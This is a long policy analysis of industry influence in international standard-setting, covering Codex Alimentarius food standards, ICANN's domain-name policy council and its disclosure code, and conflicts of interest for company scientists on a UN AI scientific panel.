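Members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt a standard.

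Codex standards are voluntary and become enforceable only when a country writes them into its own law, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* explains. They carry weight mainly because World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements dating from 1995 treat Codex as the reference point for national food rules. The WTO presumes that a national rule following a Codex standard is not an unnecessary barrier to trade. Other countries can challenge a stricter rule, and its government may have to justify it scientifically. *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2019) points out that Codex meant its standards as a minimum for national rules, while the WTO's wording makes them more like a maximum.

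Chile, Ecuador, Peru and Thailand have had to answer questions at the WTO about mandatory labels on unhealthy food. Countries with few regulators often copy Codex texts into law word for word.

### What observers may do

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Observers* lists 246 current observers, of which 171 are non-governmental organisations, 59 are intergovernmental and 16 belong to the UN. Trade associations count as non-governmental. When Thow and colleagues wrote, about three-quarters of the non-governmental observers represented industry.

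An individual company cannot apply for observer status. An association must normally have existed for three years, have a permanent secretariat, and have members and activities in at least three countries. The heads of FAO and WHO decide on its application. Applicants must disclose their funding sources, but industry funding does not disqualify them.

Observers receive every working paper in advance, and Codex circulates their written views to members in full. They may speak when the chair invites them and can propose amendments in writing as late as step 8, but they cannot vote. Much of the drafting takes place between meetings in electronic working groups, where observers may do everything members do unless the committee decides otherwise. These groups cannot make decisions, but the committee usually starts from their text.

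An industry body can supply the first draft. Under the 2023 manual, work on milk products and cheeses starts from recommendations by the International Dairy Federation, which represents the dairy sector. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) lists the milk committee as active again, so this procedure is still relevant.

The manual also normally bars an association from attending a meeting separately if a larger observer is there to represent it. But one company can still appear on many national delegations, which are industry's second route into meetings. According to *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?*, governments regularly invite company staff to join their delegations as technical advisers. An adviser may speak on a particular point if the head of delegation asks and the chair agrees. An alternate,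 who stands in for the country's representative, may speak and vote. Each government decides who fills these roles, so a company employee can cast a country's vote.

### Counting the participants

In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) used meeting reports to count attendees by employer at the labelling committee's five meetings between 2016 and 2023. The committee was writing guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the symbols that tell shoppers how healthy a product is, such as Britain's traffic lights or Chile's stop signs. The table shows the averages beside the same breakdown for the nutrition committee, which was revising a standard on infant foods.

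| | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **National delegates** | | |
| Health ministries | 13.5% | 21.9% |
| Other ministries, such as agriculture and trade | 59.8% | 37.2% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Civil society | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| **Observers** | | |
| Industry | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| Civil society | 9.1% | 13.8% |

For the labelling committee, the study's abstract gives higher shares of observers, 84.2 percent for industry and 12.2 percent for public health groups, and does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures give about seven industry observers for every one from civil society. Seven industry organisations, but no civil society organisations, attended all five meetings.

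At one time or another, Abbott, which makes infant formula, had staff on 17 national delegations to the labelling committee. Coca-Cola had staff on 16 and Nestlé on 10. Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique each sent an industry representative as their only delegate at least once. Costa Rica and New Zealand together chaired the working group that drafted the guidelines.

The official lists can understate industry's share. At one nutrition committee meeting, 11 of Vietnam's 21 delegates were listed without an employer. An internet search linked five of the 11 to industry, which raised industry's total to 12 of the 21.

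These figures measure presence, and they show that industry was not the largest group on the delegations. Most labelling delegates worked for ministries such as agriculture and trade, and their governments chose to send them instead of health officials. If the guidelines favoured trade over health, many governments may have wanted that.

### Labels on the front of the pack

The argument was mainly about warning labels such as "high in sugar". Consumer and health groups wanted the guidelines to cover them, partly so that countries using them could defend themselves at the WTO. Industry associations called the warnings alarmist and discriminatory and preferred labels that also showed a product's good points.

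The International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), the trade association for infant formula and similar products, wanted special dietary foods exempt from labelling, arguing that labels would discriminate against them. But it called an exemption for gluten-free foods deceptive. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that industry arguments like these seemed to depend on whether a label would help sell the product.

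The working group began in 2017 with 44 countries and 20 observers. Fourteen of the observers represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health. Twelve member states supported warnings and 14, counting the EU as one, opposed them.

The committee finished the text in 2021 without settling whether front-of-pack labels include warnings. It also did not adopt industry's demand that labels be "non-discriminatory". It exempted infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes. Some breastfeeding groups also wanted these exemptions, because they feared that companies would use the labels as advertising. Governments could decide on other exemptions. That suited the makers of sports drinks, which health groups had wanted the guidelines to cover, but the United States and New Zealand had also asked for it.

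Industry may have influenced this outcome, but the record does not prove it. A 12–14 split among governments would be enough to explain why the guidelines do not mention warnings. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that arguments from rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had a disproportionate influence. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that those groups were more numerous and that parts of the text match what they wanted. They acknowledge that the link between their findings and the final guidelines may appear unclear, partly because Codex reports often leave out who took which position. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funded the study as part of a wider programme on ultra-processed foods, also had a view on the subject.

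Industry could also have influenced governments' positions at home, which participant lists would not show. Thow and colleagues interviewed 28 people between July 2017 and April 2018: nine staff of international organisations, seven from health and consumer groups, six academics and six national officials who handle Codex business. Everyone agreed that country delegations make the decisions. All the public health interviewees thought industry strongly influenced the delegations through lobbying, technical knowledge and the money to attend every meeting. Two people from Latin America described corrupt attempts to get officials to block nutrition policies. The national officials said that industry representatives did not sway decisions.

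Officials were unlikely to tell interviewers that companies steer them, and health advocates who had been losing arguments might have overestimated their opponents' power. Everyone invited from industry declined or did not reply. The interviews ended three years before the committee finished the guidelines, so they show that experienced participants perceived influence, but not that it changed the text.

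### Formula for older babies

The revised standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children aged six months to three years, is a better test because the nutrition committee decided several separate questions. In 2010 New Zealand proposed revising the 1987 standard, and the committee argued over the main points between 2015 and 2019.

Manufacturers often sell infant formula as number 1, follow-up formula as number 2 and toddler milk as number 3, in similar packaging. WHO calls this cross-promotion, because an advertisement for number 3 also promotes number 1, which some countries ban companies from advertising. The committee at first agreed to ban cross-promotion by name. The United States objected that Codex had not defined the term and that it could create barriers to trade, and the industry group ISDI called the wording on images and colours subjective. In 2019, after the labelling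 committee confirmed that the term was undefined, 11 delegations that had supported the ban agreed to drop the word. The committee then deleted it but still prohibited cross-promotional images, text and numbers for the product aimed at older infants.

The old standard allowed 3.0 to 5.5 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, which newer research had found to be too much. ISDI argued that a minimum of 1.65 grams was enough. It also wanted manufacturers to be able to "scientifically substantiate" products with less protein than the minimum, which would have let them rely on research they had paid for. The committee set the minimum at 1.8 grams and required national or regional authorities to evaluate lower-protein products clinically. It also cut the maximum for older infants to 3.0 grams.

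Exporting countries with many industry delegates generally opposed limits on sweet ingredients. For children over one, the committee still banned added sucrose and fructose and limited all carbohydrates other than lactose, the sugar in milk, to 2.5 grams per 100 kilocalories.

Industry lost on sugar and on clinical evaluation, although it supplied more than a quarter of the national delegates and most of the observers. It did better on packaging. If WHO's guidance is the benchmark, deleting the term "cross-promotion" moved the text towards industry's interest, which is one part of the test for capture. The cause is harder to establish. Burkina Faso and Mali were among the countries that changed sides, and both had sent only government officials that year. They may have given in to pressure or decided that most of the ban was better than more years of delay. Kenya, whose delegation included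 industry representatives, had spoken against cross-promotion in 2017.

Chile's case is another reason not to infer the industry's influence from its presence. Chile's delegation to the labelling committee in 2019 included a Coca-Cola employee, but Boatwright and colleagues class Chile among the governments that argued for public health.

### Experts assess, governments decide

Codex separates risk assessment (how dangerous a substance is and how much of it people consume) from risk management (what to do about it). Under the manual, independent experts convened by FAO and WHO have the main responsibility for assessment, and Codex members make the management decisions. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives assesses additives and veterinary drugs, and a similar body assesses pesticides. The manual gives scientific integrity and fewer conflicts of interest as reasons for the separation.

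A Codex committee usually begins by putting a substance on a priority list, as members did in 2012 with zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on muscle. FAO and WHO then publish a call for data. The manufacturer usually sends the experts most of the toxicology data, often including unpublished studies. For pesticides, the experts also review field trials that measure the residue left when farmers use the largest amounts any country authorises.

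The experts use the toxicology data to estimate an acceptable daily intake. Suppose it is 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. If Codex allows 10 micrograms of residue per kilogram of meat, someone who eats 300 grams takes in 3 micrograms, or 5 percent of the safe amount. If the true safe intake were more than 20 times lower, the same meal would exceed it. A company could therefore affect the result far more by leaving out an unfavourable study than by arguing over the residue limit in a meeting.

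The manual has several safeguards against this. FAO and WHO should choose experts openly for their expertise, experience and independence, and should publicly document any potential conflict of interest. Reports should state uncertainties and record minority opinions. Risk managers should settle the general approach before an assessment begins, so that nobody can adjust the method once the answer is known. The experts should consider all available data, but they can only consider studies they know about.

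Companies also have an incentive to submit data. If there is evidence of a risk but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not write a standard, though it can consider a code of practice. A drug maker that submits no data is therefore unlikely to get a residue limit, and without one, other countries can more easily keep out its customers' meat. Unravelling requires this kind of disadvantage for companies that withhold data.

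The separation has been weaker in nutrition. FAO and WHO also have an expert body for nutrition, but member states can bring in outside research, and it is unclear how Codex checks who produced it. In the work on follow-up formula, several delegations relied on an international expert group's report that favoured less protein and more carbohydrate. Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers had funded the report, yet its authors declared no conflict of interest. Disagreement among governments, rather than screening of the evidence, kept the committee from adopting the higher carbohydrate limit for young children that six countries had drawn from the report.

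Labels fit the two-part scheme badly. Codex developed its idea of risk for hazards such as toxins, where experts can estimate a safe dose. They have no similar way to calculate whether a warning on a biscuit packet will reduce heart disease in 20 years.

### Ractopamine, 69 to 67

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat. Some large exporters allow it, while the EU and China kept out meat containing it. The exporters wanted a Codex limit because it would help them challenge such bans.

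The expert committee confirmed that the drug was safe at the proposed limits in 2004, 2006 and 2010, the last time using data from China, according to the trade publication eFeedLink (2012). Governments still could not agree, and in 2011 members voted 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, against deciding the matter by secret ballot. The US trade office (USTR) and agriculture department said in a joint statement that political considerations should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority.

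On 5 July 2012, members adopted the limits in an open vote of 69 to 67, with seven abstentions (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*). If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. Supporters included the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012). Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests.

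The division of labour partly held. Governments argued for years without changing the experts' conclusion, and the experts left the decision to them. But the arrangement was meant to give both sides a shared set of facts, and it did not. The EU's own risk assessor, the European Food Safety Authority, found the data insufficient to propose any limit. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) explained that a risk could not be ruled out, though the Authority had not shown that ractopamine was harmful. Two competent scientific bodies had set different standards of proof, and a vote among governments could not settle which was right.

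The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) counted the vote among the actions that affirmed the importance of science. In October the Council of the European Union (2012), where national ministers meet, regretted that members had adopted a standard by a margin of two votes instead of by consensus. In *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, Alemanno and Capodieci expected the decision to set off another long transatlantic trade dispute.

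Meat exporters gained from the vote, but that does not make it a case of regulatory capture. Governments openly pursued their farmers' interests under the agreed rules, and the independent experts supported the limits. The argument for capture would be stronger if the drug's maker had withheld studies from the experts, but nothing in the public record of the vote suggests that it did.

### The case for letting them in

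Codex's defenders can argue, first, that governments make the decisions. The vote on ractopamine and the split over warnings support this, since states disagreed for reasons of their own. But the formal rule is less reassuring when a delegation consists of one company employee. It also matters less in the electronic working groups, where most of the text takes shape and observers take part on nearly the same terms as members.

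Expertise is a stronger argument for admitting observers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission maintains that it would have little authority without their contributions, and some of these are plainly useful. In 2025, for example, ISDI launched a website on laboratory methods for testing special dietary foods, with support from AOAC International, which validates such methods. Any competent chemist can check whether a method works, so ISDI's commercial interest matters less. Poor countries particularly need this help, because few have laboratories or specialists to spare. On average, only three of the roughly 61 countries at each labelling meeting were low-income.

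But other participants also have expertise, and on some questions theirs is better than industry's. Helen Keller International, a health charity, brought the nutrition committee evidence from Cambodia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania that companies were using the packaging of one formula to promote another. Kenya and Tanzania pointed out that parents there water down formula and other foods for young children contain little protein, so a low protein minimum could leave some children malnourished. Much of the research behind the proposed minimum came from European infants.

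Industry is also often divided, which makes its advice more informative. Dairy producers wanted more protein in follow-up formula, because the protein comes from milk, while other manufacturers wanted less. The International Dairy Federation supported a 10 percent limit on added sugars other than lactose, a position closer to that of the health groups than to ISDI's. Its members had a commercial reason to prefer milk sugar, but the committee still learned that part of the industry thought it could accept a strict limit.

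There was no such division on cross-promotion. No company stood to gain from the ban, so the evidence for it had to come from governments, UN agencies and a few charities with small budgets, such as Helen Keller International and the International Baby Food Action Network. ISDI had 22 member associations, and Nestlé belonged to all of them. In 2004 Codex set up a trust fund to help poorer countries attend, which raised $18 million of the $40 million it sought in its first 12 years.

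## Firms as policy makers: the domain name industry at ICANN

At ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, companies vote in their own right and governments advise. At Codex, a food company gets a vote only if a government puts one of its employees on a national delegation.

The companies most affected by ICANN's policies are registries and registrars. A registry runs an ending such as .com or .org and keeps the master list of names under it. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells those names to the public. The best argument for giving both a vote is that their contracts with ICANN oblige them to follow policies it has not yet written.

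The council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) manages policy for generic domain name endings, the ones that do not belong to a country. These endings account for about 65 percent of all domain names, according to Afnic's *ICANN* (2022), a guide by the registry for France's .fr. The policy covers how ICANN creates new endings, what registrars must offer customers, how to settle disputes over a name, and who may see its owner's details.

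### Two houses and a double majority

The council has 20 voting members in two houses. Companies under contract with ICANN sit in one, and everyone else sits in the other.

| House | Who holds the votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 |
| | Registrars | 3 |
| | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties | Business users, trademark interests and internet providers | 6 |
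| | Non-commercial groups | 6 |
| | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |

Registries and registrars have more power than their six of the 20 votes suggest. Under ICANN's bylaws (ICANN, 2012), a motion needs a simple majority in each house unless a special rule applies. Four members of the contracted house can therefore defeat a motion that the other 16 councillors support, so the six company councillors can block one by themselves if they vote together.

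When registries and registrars disagree, neither group's three councillors can block a motion alone, but either group can with the appointee's vote. The appointee in the other house can likewise settle a dispute between commercial and non-commercial members. Afnic points out that these two appointees have influence out of proportion to their combined tenth of the votes.

In the hypothetical vote on a notification standard, the same design would put the five developers in a house of their own, where three of them could block a standard that all 50 states wanted. If the five voted alongside the states instead, they could defeat only a close proposal.

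Starting work on a policy is much easier than adopting one. Under the 2012 rules, the council must commission an issues report, the first step towards a policy, if more than a quarter of each house or a majority of one house asks for it. Trademark owners and civil society groups can therefore force the council to study a new duty for registrars, but they can't adopt it without some votes from the contracted house. When the two houses disagree, the existing rules stay in force.

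### The board, the governments and the engineers

The council's recommendations go to ICANN's board, which has 16 voting directors. The GNSO chooses two, the Nominating Committee chooses eight, and other parts of ICANN fill most of the remaining seats. If a supermajority of the council backs a policy, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds, or at least 11 directors.

The board sometimes declines to adopt policy recommendations. In 2023 it declined one on how to judge whether two proposed domain endings look too alike, and the GNSO Council set up a team the following April to write a replacement. Reversing a policy the board has adopted is harder. ICANN had no specific procedure for this in January 2026, when the Intellectual Property Constituency (2026), which represents trademark interests, called the council's proposed procedure imperfect.

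Governments sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board has to take their advice into account and explain any decision to depart from it. If no government formally objects to a piece of advice, rejecting it takes 60 percent of the board, or ten directors, under a rule proposed by CCWG-Accountability, the group that drafted ICANN's 2016 reforms. Overruling a supermajority of the council takes eleven. A single government can remove the 60 percent requirement by objecting to the advice.

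In 2016, governments also gained a place in ICANN's "Empowered Community". Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), its five groups, which include the governments' committee and the GNSO, can act together to remove directors or reject a budget.

Two further committees give technical advice. The board appoints the engineers and researchers on the Security and Stability Advisory Committee, many of whom work for companies in the industry. The Root Server System Advisory Committee represents the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the machines that tell other computers where to find .com, .org and every other ending. Neither committee makes policy, votes on the council or belongs to the Empowered Community. The board can reject their advice by a simple majority.

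### Where influence lies

Anyone may comment on an ICANN proposal, but comments seem to have had little effect on its early decisions. In a preliminary study published in 2004, Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center reviewed about 100,000 posts to ICANN's email lists and online forums. They found no strong correlation between comments for or against proposals and what the board then did. The board appeared to rely more on its staff and on the supporting organisations, including the GNSO.

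By their count, the board had passed 723 resolutions, 597 of them without a dissenting vote, and only ten of its 42 past and current directors had ever voted no.

A weak correlation does not show that the board ignored good arguments. Forum posters are not a representative sample of internet users, and a board that followed the majority of postings would be easy to manipulate. On some major issues, including the choice of a new operator for .org, the forums contained very few substantive comments. The study could not assess participation inside the supporting organisations, where companies do most of their ICANN work, so it does not show how much influence firms had. Near-unanimous votes may mean that directors deferred to staff, or that they settled their disagreements before the vote.

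In *ICANN, Inc.*, Mueller (2009), an internet governance scholar then at Syracuse University and long active in ICANN's non-commercial group, distinguishes four ways to hold an organisation to account. People can vote its leaders out, leave for a competitor, appeal to an outside authority, or speak up. He argues that ICANN had no members who could vote, no competitor people could leave for and only weak outside supervision, so it answered criticism by inviting more people to speak. His examples include the replacement of elected directors with an advisory committee for internet users and a nominating committee. In his view, participation on these terms can take the place of accountability.

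The 2016 reforms weakened this argument, since the Empowered Community can now remove directors. But the Empowered Community's members are ICANN's own constituent groups, including the industry's, and ordinary internet users still do not elect any directors.

Participation also costs money. Afnic observes that companies with a direct financial interest can pay permanent representatives to attend working groups, while volunteers cannot keep up. When groups decide by consensus, people who know what they want and attend every call usually prevail over those who care less or miss meetings. Afnic has its own interests at ICANN, but its observation is unfavorable to companies like itself. It also fits Büthe and Mattli's survey of manufacturers, which found that early and regular involvement mattered most.

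In a doctoral thesis, *Linking Governance and Performance*, Lee (2008) traced three ICANN decisions: the introduction of domain names in non-Latin scripts; a legal settlement with Verisign, the company that runs .com; and an application for .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. Lee concluded that the technical and governmental communities had captured ICANN on particular issues, and proposed the term "technical capture" for experts' often implicit influence over an organisation's policies. At ICANN, experts made stability the value that shaped most decisions.

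This is capture in a looser sense than Carpenter and Moss's, because engineers are not a regulated industry and an organisation that runs critical infrastructure has good reason to value stability. Three cases also can't show how often experts prevail. The finding still matters for a body with company scientists among its advisers, because voting records would not reveal this kind of influence. Lee wrote before ICANN split the council into two houses in 2009 and before hundreds of new top-level domains changed the industry.

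### The price of a .org name

The best-known decision in favour of a registry bypassed the council. Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, runs the .org domain, which is popular with charities. Until 2019 its contract capped increases in the wholesale price at 10 percent a year. In March 2019 ICANN's staff published a draft renewal without the cap. It drew more than 3,000 comments, nearly all of them hostile, and ICANN signed the contract on 30 June without a board vote.

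ICANN argued that the new contract brought .org's terms into line with those for newer domain endings. It also pointed out that the registry had to give six months' notice of a price rise and that customers could renew for up to ten years at the old price.

Many of the comments used a form supplied by the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors. These investors buy names to resell and pay a yearly renewal fee on each, so a one-dollar price rise costs the holder of 10,000 .org names an extra $10,000 a year. Investors also wrote much of the published criticism. Namecheap, which led the legal challenge, is a registrar and buys names at the wholesale price that the cap had limited.

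Because of the form, the number of comments is a poor measure of how many people cared. But the investors' interest does not make their argument wrong. A new charity can choose another ending if .org becomes expensive, but one that has printed the same address on its leaflets for 20 years can't easily switch, so competition between endings does little to protect existing customers. Large nonprofits, including the American broadcaster NPR, also objected.

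Even a unanimous council could not have kept the cap. Registry contracts list the subjects on which ICANN's policies can bind a registry, and the price of its services is not one of them. Mueller had pointed out ten years earlier that ICANN and each company negotiate the critical details of a contract between themselves. A company's interests are therefore probably more at stake in those negotiations than in the council.

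ICANN came under outside scrutiny after it removed price caps on .org domain names in 2019. In November of that year the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for 1.135 billion dollars. ICANN had a right to refuse the transfer, and its board did so in April 2020, about two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervises the state's nonprofits, urged it to. In December 2022 an independent panel ruling on a complaint by the registrar Namecheap found that ICANN had breached its own transparency commitments in removing the caps, but the panel did not restore the caps.

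The registry gained from the new contract. Showing capture would also require evidence that the registry brought about the change, and ICANN's staff had their own reason to want one standard contract. Still, capture is harder to dismiss because most of ICANN's income comes from fees that registries and registrars pay on domain names, whereas WHO refuses company money for its work on standards. Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly* reports a consumer lawsuit alleging that Verisign keeps its hold on .com through a financial arrangement with ICANN. This allegation also concerns a contract rather than a council vote.

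### Lawyers with secret clients

Companies openly pursue their own interests in ICANN's working groups, so other participants need to know whom each speaker represents. Everyone who joins a GNSO policy group files a statement of interest listing their employer and anyone they represent. For years, participants could write "private" on the form if professional ethics prevented them from naming a client. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers*, believes this exemption was mainly for American lawyers in private practice.

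The council began a pilot review of its procedures in 2021, and a task force failed to agree on the exemption. The supervising committee then kept the old wording so that the council could adopt the changes everyone agreed on. According to the minutes of 21 September (GNSO Council, 2023), the contracted house intended to vote the report down because the motion repeated the exemption and so seemed to endorse it. The committee's chair withdrew the motion. A second attempt to pass it failed on 25 October. Murphy reports that the non-contracted house approved it unanimously and the contracted house rejected it.

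The registries and registrars therefore used their veto to demand more disclosure. They may have been sincere, but the demand also served their interests. They take part under their own names, so a stricter rule would affect them little, and they would learn which companies were behind the trademark lawyers they negotiate with. The Business Constituency, which represents companies that use domain names, said that the registries' and registrars' statements about transparency should be treated with scepticism. Its statement appears in the Governmental Advisory Committee's *Transparency and Statements of Interests (SOIs)* (2024).

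The lawyers' side had a commercial interest too. If a lawyer had to reveal that a client planned to apply for a new domain ending, a competitor might file a rival application. Murphy gives the example of Coca-Cola's lawyer tipping off Pepsi that an application for .coke was coming. The risk was immediate because ICANN was preparing to accept applications for the first time in more than a decade. Over 1,600 arrived in the 2026 round, according to CircleID's *ICANN Should Immediately Clarify if Applicants for the Same String Can Communicate*.

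Some participants proposed that lawyers could name their clients in confidence to ICANN's staff or to a group's chair. The Business Constituency called this preposterous, because it thought ICANN leaked confidential information and it did not want one or two people deciding who could take part. The non-commercial group, by contrast, argued that clients who would not be named should not have representatives in public policy-making.

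Few people used the exemption. The committee examined 351 statements from recent policy groups and reported that at most 0.03 percent of members had invoked it. That must be an error, because one person out of 351 is about 0.3 percent. Nobody verifies the statements, so the count would also miss a lawyer who left a secret client out. Jorge Cancio, Switzerland's representative, told the contracted companies in 2024 that even ten concealed interests among 1,000 participants would tarnish the whole system.

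The council never resolved the dispute. Governments raised it in three communiqués between March 2023 and March 2024, and the board wrote a code of conduct for everyone at ICANN. ICANN (2025) reports that the first draft received 15 submissions, many of them supportive. The Intellectual Property Constituency argued that forcing lawyers to name clients would violate the human right to legal representation. The ICANN Business Constituency (2024) warned of an excessive administrative burden on companies.

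ICANN's board adopted the code on 14 September 2025. The code, which ICANN (2025) published with examples, requires participants who cannot disclose an interest to stay out of the discussion. Lawyers may watch meetings and read mailing lists without naming their client, but they must name the client before they speak, comment or join a group. Participants with a patent application that a policy could affect must disclose it or stop participating. A trade association's representative must disclose its member companies and funders.

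Codex has no equivalent disclosure rule for company employees on national delegations, as shown by the Vietnamese delegates who were listed without an employer. But ICANN's code has a similar gap, because it does not require government representatives to say who has lobbied them. A company that persuades a ministry to argue its case can therefore remain anonymous.

Enforcement is the code's weak point. Complaints go to the chair of the group concerned, who can remove someone temporarily, and ICANN's ombuds has no power to investigate. In ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026), the transcript of a session held that May, the country-code registries' group said it now asks for updates to statements of interest at every meeting. Claire Craig, speaking for the internet users' committee, said many working group members had not updated theirs. She wanted help for chairs, who are not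 investigators, and asked what happens when a chair's own interests are in doubt.

Avri Doria, a consultant and former board member, raised a case that disclosure may not cover. Consultants are always looking for their next contract and may shade their views to please a company that is interviewing them, but they can't reveal the interview and no money has changed hands. Greg DiBiase, who led the session for the board with its chair, thought participants had to disclose whom they represent, not whom they would like to represent, but he promised to take the question back to the board. In 2023, as one of the registrars' councillors, he had spoken against the exemption on behalf of the contracted companies.

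### What operators know

Registries and registrars hold information that ICANN needs and outsiders can't easily get. A registry sees every registration under its domain ending, including sudden bulk purchases that may precede fraud. Registrars know what it would cost to change the software they use to sell names. Root server operators see requests for endings that don't exist.

An office may name an internal computer "mail.corp", assuming the name will never be used outside its network. If ICANN later creates a public .corp, some of the office's laptops may send private data to a stranger when staff take them home. Engineers call this a name collision. Only the root operators could see how often requests for such internal names were already leaking out of private networks.

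Verisign, which runs .com and two of the 13 root server addresses, warned about name collisions in 2013, shortly before ICANN was due to launch hundreds of new endings that would compete with .com. Its rivals had reason to distrust the warning. But root operators had for years contributed traffic samples to a shared research archive, and a consultancy hired by ICANN used them to check the warning. It found that .home and .corp were by far the riskiest proposed endings, and ICANN has kept both out of the root. The warning was useful despite Verisign's commercial interest because others had data to test it.

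Where no such data existed, the council tried to create it. Trademark owners and the police wanted a system for requesting the identity of domain owners, and participants disagreed about how many people would use it. In September 2023 the council set up a standing committee to study usage of a simple trial service before deciding on the full system. Theo Geurts, a registrar's representative, predicted that there would be very few requests. That prediction suited registrars, who would have had to answer the requests. The trial could test it only imperfectly because registrars joined voluntarily, so low usage might mean that few people wanted the data or that few expected to get it.

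### Advice without a vote

The Security and Stability Advisory Committee writes its reports in small working parties and then seeks agreement among the full membership. In each report, the committee says where to find the members' statements of interest and lists anyone who objected or withdrew from the work. The board can see whether the experts were unanimous and whether someone with a conflict took part.

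The committee's advice on "dotless" names prevailed even though Google wanted something else. A dotless name is an ending used alone as an address, such as "search" with nothing before it. In 2012 the committee advised against them because many programs treat a single word as the name of a machine on the local network. A year later Google asked to run .search this way. A committee of the board prohibited dotless names in August 2013.

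Advice may improve when the people who write it cannot vote on it. A council report has to win a majority in both houses, so its wording reflects what each group will accept. In 2023 the disclosure report failed over one clause, although everyone had agreed on the rest. The security committee can publish an unwelcome finding without the agreement of the companies it affects, and members who disagree can publish their dissent.

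Losing the vote does not remove a member's interest in the outcome, however. Many members work for registries, registrars or large technology companies, and in Crawford and Sobel's model an adviser who never votes still slants advice if they care about the result. The root server committee is a clearer case, because its members advise ICANN on a system that their own organisations run. Published interests, recorded dissent and data that others can examine seem to matter more as safeguards, and the council could adopt all three without giving up its votes.

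The two bodies also receive different questions. Any engineer can check whether software mishandles a one-word address, but not who should pay to identify the owner of a domain name. The security committee's reports might therefore look better than the council's even if the same people wrote both. Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of their advice on similar questions, so ICANN's record supports keeping technical findings separate from bargaining but does not prove that the vote itself makes advice worse.

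The security committee's advice is independent, but it can be slow. In November 2017 the board asked the committee to study name collisions. The committee, whose members are volunteers with other jobs, delivered its final advice in 2024.

### ICANN's defence

ICANN is more open than the FATF or Codex. Anyone can join most GNSO working groups, and ICANN publishes its mailing lists, meeting recordings and public comments. The dispute over lawyers' clients is easy to reconstruct because the minutes name the speakers and the trade press could report how each house voted. Nobody outside the FATF's member governments could write a comparable account of how banks won the concession on card payments.

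The board's own records are less impressive. According to *ICANN financial data dump a damp squib?*, a collection of trade press reports, the board approved the minutes of 14 meetings at once in May 2022, the oldest of them ten months late. Many of the minutes included little of the discussion. ICANN also proposed wider grounds for refusing requests for documents. The registries objected, although the change would have protected companies' commercial information as well as ICANN's.

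ICANN's appeal procedures are stronger than anything a company or a charity could use against the FATF. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the board to reconsider or take the case to an independent panel. The deadlines are short, at 15 days for a reconsideration request and normally 30 for independent review (DiBiase, 2023, *ICANN Grant Program session at ICANN78*). ICANN has lost cases, including Namecheap's and one over the ending .web brought by Afilias, a registry company. But independent review is a form of arbitration, and a company competing for a valuable ending can justify the legal fees more easily than a charity facing a higher renewal price.

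ICANN's defenders also point to its results. The domain name system has kept working while the number of users grew vastly and more than 1,000 domain endings were added. Palfrey and colleagues stressed that they were criticizing ICANN's procedures, not the quality of its technical coordination. Much of the credit for the system's reliability belongs to the root server operators, who are mostly independent of ICANN and do not take orders from its council. The industry and the public also agree most closely on stability, since a registry earns nothing from names that do not work. Companies with votes therefore had little reason to endanger it, and the disputes over prices and disclosure arose where their interests and the public's were further apart.

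## Company scientists serving as individual experts

Many members of ICANN's security committee work for companies that its advice affects, but they give that advice as individuals. Diplomats call this serving in a personal capacity. The body appoints people for their own knowledge, and they formally represent neither an employer nor a state. Codex's expert committees work the same way. A company whose scientist joins such a body gains no rights in it, but the scientist may write part of the body's text.

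### Shares, pay and secrets

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the legal status of "experts on mission". According to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. This rules out instructions from an employer, but a company scientist may still know which findings her employer would like and have an interest in reaching them.

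Suppose a scientist at a frontier developer joins a panel while she has 2 million dollars in company shares that she will forfeit if she leaves within three years. The panel is considering a critical finding. A 5 percent chance that the finding leads to a rule that cuts the company's value by 2 percent would cost her 2,000 dollars on average. A 2 percent chance that she loses her job over the finding would add 40,000 dollars. On these invented figures, the financial risk from losing her job is 20 times the risk from a fall in the share price, so a conflict-of-interest rule that dealt only with share prices would miss most of the problem.

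A company scientist may still give honest advice. Leading AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, and many care more about their reputation among other scientists than about one employer's approval. But other members and readers cannot tell which of these motives is stronger.

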